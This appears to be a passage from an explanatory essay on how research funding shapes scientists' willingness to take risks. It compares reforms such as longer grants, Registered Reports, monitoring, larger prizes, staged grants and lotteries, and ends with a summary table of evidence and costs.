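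Myers and Tham also asked professors how much money they would give up for a longer grant. On average, they would give up about 57,000 dollars per extra year, or 7 per cent of a typical grant in the survey. Those who disliked risk more were willing to give up more, so a funder who offers longer but smaller grants may attract more cautious applicants.

These answers are hypothetical, and few of the professors invited completed the survey. Real examples are scarce, because fewer than 1.5 per cent of American grants between 2000 and 2012 lasted more than six years and were worth less than a million dollars. Canada ran seven-year grants for health researchers, then phased them out, apparently without anyone checking whether they had improved the science.

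A long grant also protects a scientist only if the funder cannot easily withdraw it, and in Manso's theory exploration depends on that commitment. The American think tank IFP objects to the White House's proposed grant rules partly for this reason. IFP notes that until recently, scientists who met their grant's conditions could count on receiving the money.

### Rewarding the plan instead of the result

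Once a journal accepts the plan of a Registered Report, it must publish the study whatever the results, provided the scientist follows the plan. *Towards an OSF-based Registered Report Template for Software Engineering Controlled Experiments* (2026) describes the format for experiments on software development, so its use has spread beyond psychology, where much of the evidence comes from.

The format lets reviewers see how ambitious the question is, gives the scientist a paper even if the answer is disappointing, and produces a report that proves someone did the work. In the theory, that proof matters most.

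In the earlier example with three possible results, hidden effort lowered the community's preferred risk from 0.40 to 0.305. Suppose half of the failed projects now end in a null result that the field accepts as proof of work and rewards like an ordinary paper. The community then prefers a risk of about 0.34, average output rises from 1.755 to 1.78, and the scientist's payoff rises from 0.858 to 0.905. If every failure came with such proof, effort would be fully visible and the conflict would disappear.

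There is good evidence that null results are normally missing from the published literature. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites Daniele Fanelli's count of more than 4,600 papers from 1990 to 2007, in which the share reporting positive results passed 80 per cent after 1999 and peaked at 88.6 per cent in 2005. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that the data supported the first hypothesis in 96 per cent of 152 standard psychology papers but in only 44 per cent of 71 Registered Reports in the field.

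Suppose psychologists tested the same mix of hypotheses in Registered Reports and standard papers, and 44 out of every 100 were right. For the standard papers to show 96 per cent, only about 2 of the 56 null results could have appeared as null results. The other 54 would have gone unpublished or been turned into positive results during the analysis. But the mix may differ, because scientists may prefer Registered Reports for hypotheses they doubt or for repeating studies they distrust. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical reform, treats the gap as consistent with less selective reporting but notes that this kind of comparison cannot identify the cause.

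Scientists can also avoid null results by choosing an easy test. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* reports a review by Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations of fluid flow. The new method beat the traditional one in 93 per cent of them, but 79 per cent of those wins came against a weak version of the traditional method. Favouring positive results rewards this kind of caution too, and a promise to publish whatever the result removes the reason for it.

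These figures don't show that scientists choose bolder projects when publication is certain. *Reputation, Risk, and Visibility* (2025) models the format as one that makes failures much more visible and successes only slightly more so, and suggests ways to test the effect, such as measuring how novel each registered plan is. Greater visibility could also deter scientists who fear that a failure will look like a lack of talent.

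Gross and Bergstrom also warn that reviewers who approve a plan in advance tend to see little value in testing an idea they think is wrong, as in the earlier example of life on Mars. A Registered Report therefore protects a scientist whose study may fail, but not one whose idea the field rejects. Gross and Bergstrom add that the format suits surveys, clinical trials and replications better than mathematics or theory, where there is often no plan to approve. Mathematicians' effort is also among the hardest to see, so the reform helps least in some of the fields where hidden effort should matter most.

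Journals that publish null results after the fact don't need to approve studies in advance. But a null result is useful evidence of work only if readers can tell a careful study from a careless one. If a field gave full credit for any null result, scientists could most easily earn a living by running quick studies that were unlikely to find anything.

### Watching scientists work

Monitoring scientists directly, as with the lawyers' billable hours that Musser mentioned, would address the cause of the conflict. But scientists prize their autonomy, as Bergstrom's objection showed.

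How much monitoring scientists should accept depends on how likely their projects are to succeed. In the three-result example, making effort visible raises the scientist's payoff by 0.084, while the burden of doing the work is 0.4. Scientists would therefore refuse monitoring if they disliked it more than about a fifth as much as they dislike the work. For the single project that succeeds nine times in ten, the gain is only 0.010, and almost any irritation would outweigh it. For the one that succeeds one time in four, the gain is 0.301, so scientists who spend their careers on projects that will probably fail should accept a good deal of monitoring.

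Hours are a poor measure of research effort, though. A scientist paid by the hour has a reason to log more hours but not to think harder. A colleague or manager who understands the work can judge it better than someone reading a timesheet, so Curry's proposal for better line management is more promising, provided that universities have money of their own to award.

The NIH's own laboratories come close to such an arrangement, since the employer pays for the research and can also see it. They take about a tenth of the agency's budget and employ some 6,000 scientists, with long-term funding intended to support risky work. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2012), in *NIH Peer Review*, found the programme hard to evaluate because outsiders can learn little about how it allocates money and effort. Critics have complained that rigid federal pay scales make it hard for the laboratories to keep their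 best people.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which the government modelled on the American defence research agency DARPA, lets individual programme directors choose projects they expect to produce breakthroughs. A director who follows a project closely can learn how bold it was and whether the team worked hard. Curry thinks the agency is a reasonable bet but knows of no study comparing the productivity of the American agencies it is modelled on with that of ordinary grants. Even a well-informed director cannot give a scientist a reputation in the field, so a project that fails under a sympathetic director may still leave its scientists with nothing to add to their CVs.

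### Bigger prizes for breakthroughs

Larger rewards for major discoveries make the reward schedule steeper but leave effort and risk hidden. This is the planner's method, and it leaves scientists worse off. Bergstrom pointed out in posts about the paper that when the budget is fixed, the money for the prizes has to come from people who earn less.

With square-root utility, for example, raising the utility of someone paid 4 by 0.1 requires 0.41 more in pay. Cutting the pay of someone paid 1 by the same 0.41 lowers their utility by 0.23.

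A foundation that brings new money takes nothing from anyone, but it gets little for what it spends. In the three-result example, the community pays 4.04 for a major paper. To get scientists to choose the output-maximising risk, an outside funder would have to raise this to about 7.82. That would cost 0.91 per scientist and increase average output by only 0.045, because most of the money would go to major papers that scientists would have written anyway. A smaller top-up, to 5.10, would cost 0.24 and add 0.033. Output in this example changes little near its peak, so extra output would cost less in a field where bold projects produced far more than safe ones.

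The calculation also assumes that the community does not partly undo the prize by giving more credit for modest papers.

### A higher floor under pay

Scientists would be more willing to risk failure if it harmed them less. Bergstrom notes that a funding agency can spread its risk over many projects and a single scientist usually cannot, so the agency could bear more of the risk, though not all of it, because it cannot observe how hard scientists work.

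The three-result example shows how this limits the reform. Suppose an outside funder gives every scientist one extra unit of guaranteed pay, on top of the average of 1.755 they already receive. Failure then hurts less, and a scientist who works would choose a risk of about 0.33 instead of 0.305. But the reward for working also matters less, because an extra unit of pay adds less utility for someone who already has more. Working would add only 0.31 to a scientist's utility from pay, while the effort would reduce their utility by 0.4, so scientists would do better to stop working.

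The community could respond by widening the pay gap between success and failure until work was worthwhile again. Everyone would then be richer, but the community would prefer exactly the same risk as before, 0.305. The exact match depends on the square-root utility function, but more generally, a floor under pay makes failure less harmful and effort harder to motivate.

Guaranteed research funding should reduce scientists' incentive to work by much less than guaranteed pay would, because it buys equipment and help instead of comfort. Curry suggests giving every researcher enough to employ one postdoctoral researcher or technician for ten years, and Ghent University has introduced a small scheme of this kind. Scientists could start projects without first persuading a panel, which would probably help ideas that reviewers would reject, and they would spend less time on applications. But a scientist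 whose project failed would still have no paper to show a hiring committee.

### Funders who ask for risk and then for results

Gross and Bergstrom consider it a defensible compromise for funders to invite bold proposals and then ask for past results, but some funders seem not to notice the tension between the two. Bergstrom told Musser about a document in which the European Research Council boasted that 80 per cent of the projects in its programme for high-risk, high-reward research had produced major advances. With that success rate, either the council is remarkably good at choosing projects or the projects were not very risky.

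NIH review panels also rely on past results, though less obviously. They want so much preliminary data that, as Azoulay and colleagues put it in *NIH Peer Review*, grants work more like prizes for finished research. Applicants have often completed two of a proposal's three aims before submitting it. Established laboratories can use their current grant to prepare the next proposal, but newcomers have no earlier grant to draw on. Scientists won their first major NIH grant an average of about 7 years after the doctorate in 1965 and almost 13 years after it in 2005, though longer training may explain part of the change.

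Scientists can still sometimes use grants for risky projects. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it almost certain to fail. He spent nearly all the money on it. It worked, and the NIH renewed the grant in 1984. The reviewers told him they were glad he had ignored their advice, and he shared a Nobel prize for the technique in 2007. Capecchi has said that his funding would have ended abruptly if he had not had strong results in time.

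Bergstrom would like agencies to fund people, let them follow their interests and judge them afterwards. That would have spared Capecchi the reviewers' doubts about his idea, but it would not have protected him if the experiments had failed, because judging people by results is what penalizes failure. Waiting long enough before judging them would help.

Another idea is to reward funders for taking risks. Michael Nielsen and Kanjun Qiu, in an essay that Curry discusses, suggest "failure audits", in which an agency dismisses grant managers whose projects fail less than half the time. This would end the boast about 80 per cent. But a manager who picks bad projects or chooses carelessly would also pass the audit. The agency, like the scientific community, could not tell whether a project failed because it was risky or because of a lack of effort.

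Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024), in *Designing Scientific Grants*, favour grants that pay out in stages, because these encourage scientists to use the money productively. The funder can look at the work at each stage, which makes effort easier to see. But a stage that ends in a review is in effect a short grant, and short grants can discourage slow and difficult projects. The blogger at Nintil raises this problem with a similar model, in which funders start many projects and quickly end the unpromising ones. Scientists may never propose a slow and difficult project if they expect to lose the money before it can work. Stages suit research that shows early signs of progress, and reviewers at each stage would have to judge whether the team had done the work, not whether it had succeeded.

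Carnehl and colleagues also discuss partial lotteries, in which a funder draws the winners at random from the proposals that pass a quality check. A lottery makes it clear that a rejected applicant may only have been unlucky. Curry suggests a milder version, in which funders tell applicants, and through them their universities, when a proposal deserved funding but the agency lacked the money. Either would protect scientists from bad luck in applying for grants but not in the research itself.

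| Reform | What it changes | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long support for chosen people | Insurance, and a longer record to judge | Howard Hughes investigators had 43 to 96 per cent more top papers, but selection may explain part of this | May suit only proven scientists; fewer papers for the money in the Pioneer scheme |
| Longer project grants | Insurance | Small effect on stated risk-taking, and only among tenured professors | May attract cautious applicants and slow work down |
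| Registered Reports | Visibility of effort and risk, and insurance against null results | 44 per cent positive results against 96 per cent; no direct evidence on choice of project | Reviewers may reject unorthodox plans; little use in theory |
| Outlets for null results | Insurance, and visibility of effort if readers can judge the work | Null results are rare in print | Easy credit for careless studies |
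| Monitoring by managers or programme directors | Visibility of effort and risk | No good comparison of outcomes | Loss of autonomy; outsiders may not accept the manager's word |
| Larger prizes for breakthroughs | Steepness of rewards | Theory only | More livelihood risk, or a high price for each extra discovery |
| Guaranteed pay | Insurance | Theory only | Weaker reason to work |
| Guaranteed research money | Need for advance approval | A small scheme at Ghent, without measured results | Does not help a scientist with nothing to publish |
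| Failure audits for funders | Funders' own incentives | Untested | Rewards careless choices as well as bold ones |
| Staged grants | Visibility of effort | Theory only | Discourages slow projects |
| Partial lotteries | Insurance against bad luck in applications | Theory only | No protection if the research fails |
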